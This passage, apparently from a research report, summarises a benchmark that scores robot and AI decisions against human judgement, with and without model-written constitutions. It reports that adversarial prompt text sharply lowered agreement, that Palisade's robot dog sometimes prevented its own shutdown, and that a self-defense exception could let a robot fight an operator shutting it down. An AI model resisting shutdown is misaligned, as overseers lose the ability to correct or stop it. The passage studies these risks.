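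*SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) tested how well such models agree with people. A language model recalled key decisions by robots and AI systems in 824 works of science fiction and popular science, described each situation, and suggested other actions, good and bad, which produced 9,056 questions. For 51 of these, people marked which actions they would want a robot to take, giving 264 labelled answers. The model also wrote rules that would have prevented the bad decisions, then merged and amended them.

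| Who decides | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| The fictional robots and AI systems | 21.2% |
| A current model without rules | 79.4% |
| The same model with a constitution | 95.8% |

If every labelled answer counts equally, the constitution reduced disagreements from about 54 to about 11. Some of the constitutions also did well on ASIMOV, a separate test that draws on real images and hospital injury reports.

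When Sermanet and colleagues added adversarial text to the prompt, agreement fell to 23.3% without a constitution, close to the level of the fictional villains, but was 92.3% with one. Those figures come from the paper's abstract. The introduction gives 51.3% and 91.9% for an adversarial setting, so the size of the fall without a constitution is uncertain, but the result with one is nearly the same. Ignorance of what people consider harmful is unlikely to explain the drop, because the model had mostly judged this correctly before the prompt changed. The drop suggests that a model can have the right category of harm and not apply it.

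The test has limits that matter for control. The published examples include only answers on which everyone agreed, so they leave out the unclear cases where a robot's concepts are most likely to differ from people's. The model also chose among written answers that described what the robot would do, whereas a warehouse robot has to recognise from its cameras that putting a box down in a particular spot would crush a cable. Palisade's robot dog sometimes prevented its shutdown even with a labelled button and plain instructions.

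Rules taken from fiction can also introduce new problems. One rule that the model derived from the play *R.U.R.* forbids violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense". Sermanet and colleagues cite it as an example of a bias towards conflict, which their amendments are meant to correct. They say that the constitutions are for research and not for uses that need safety guarantees. The exception could also undermine an off switch, because a robot that classed a shutdown as an attack could fight off the operator without breaking the rule.
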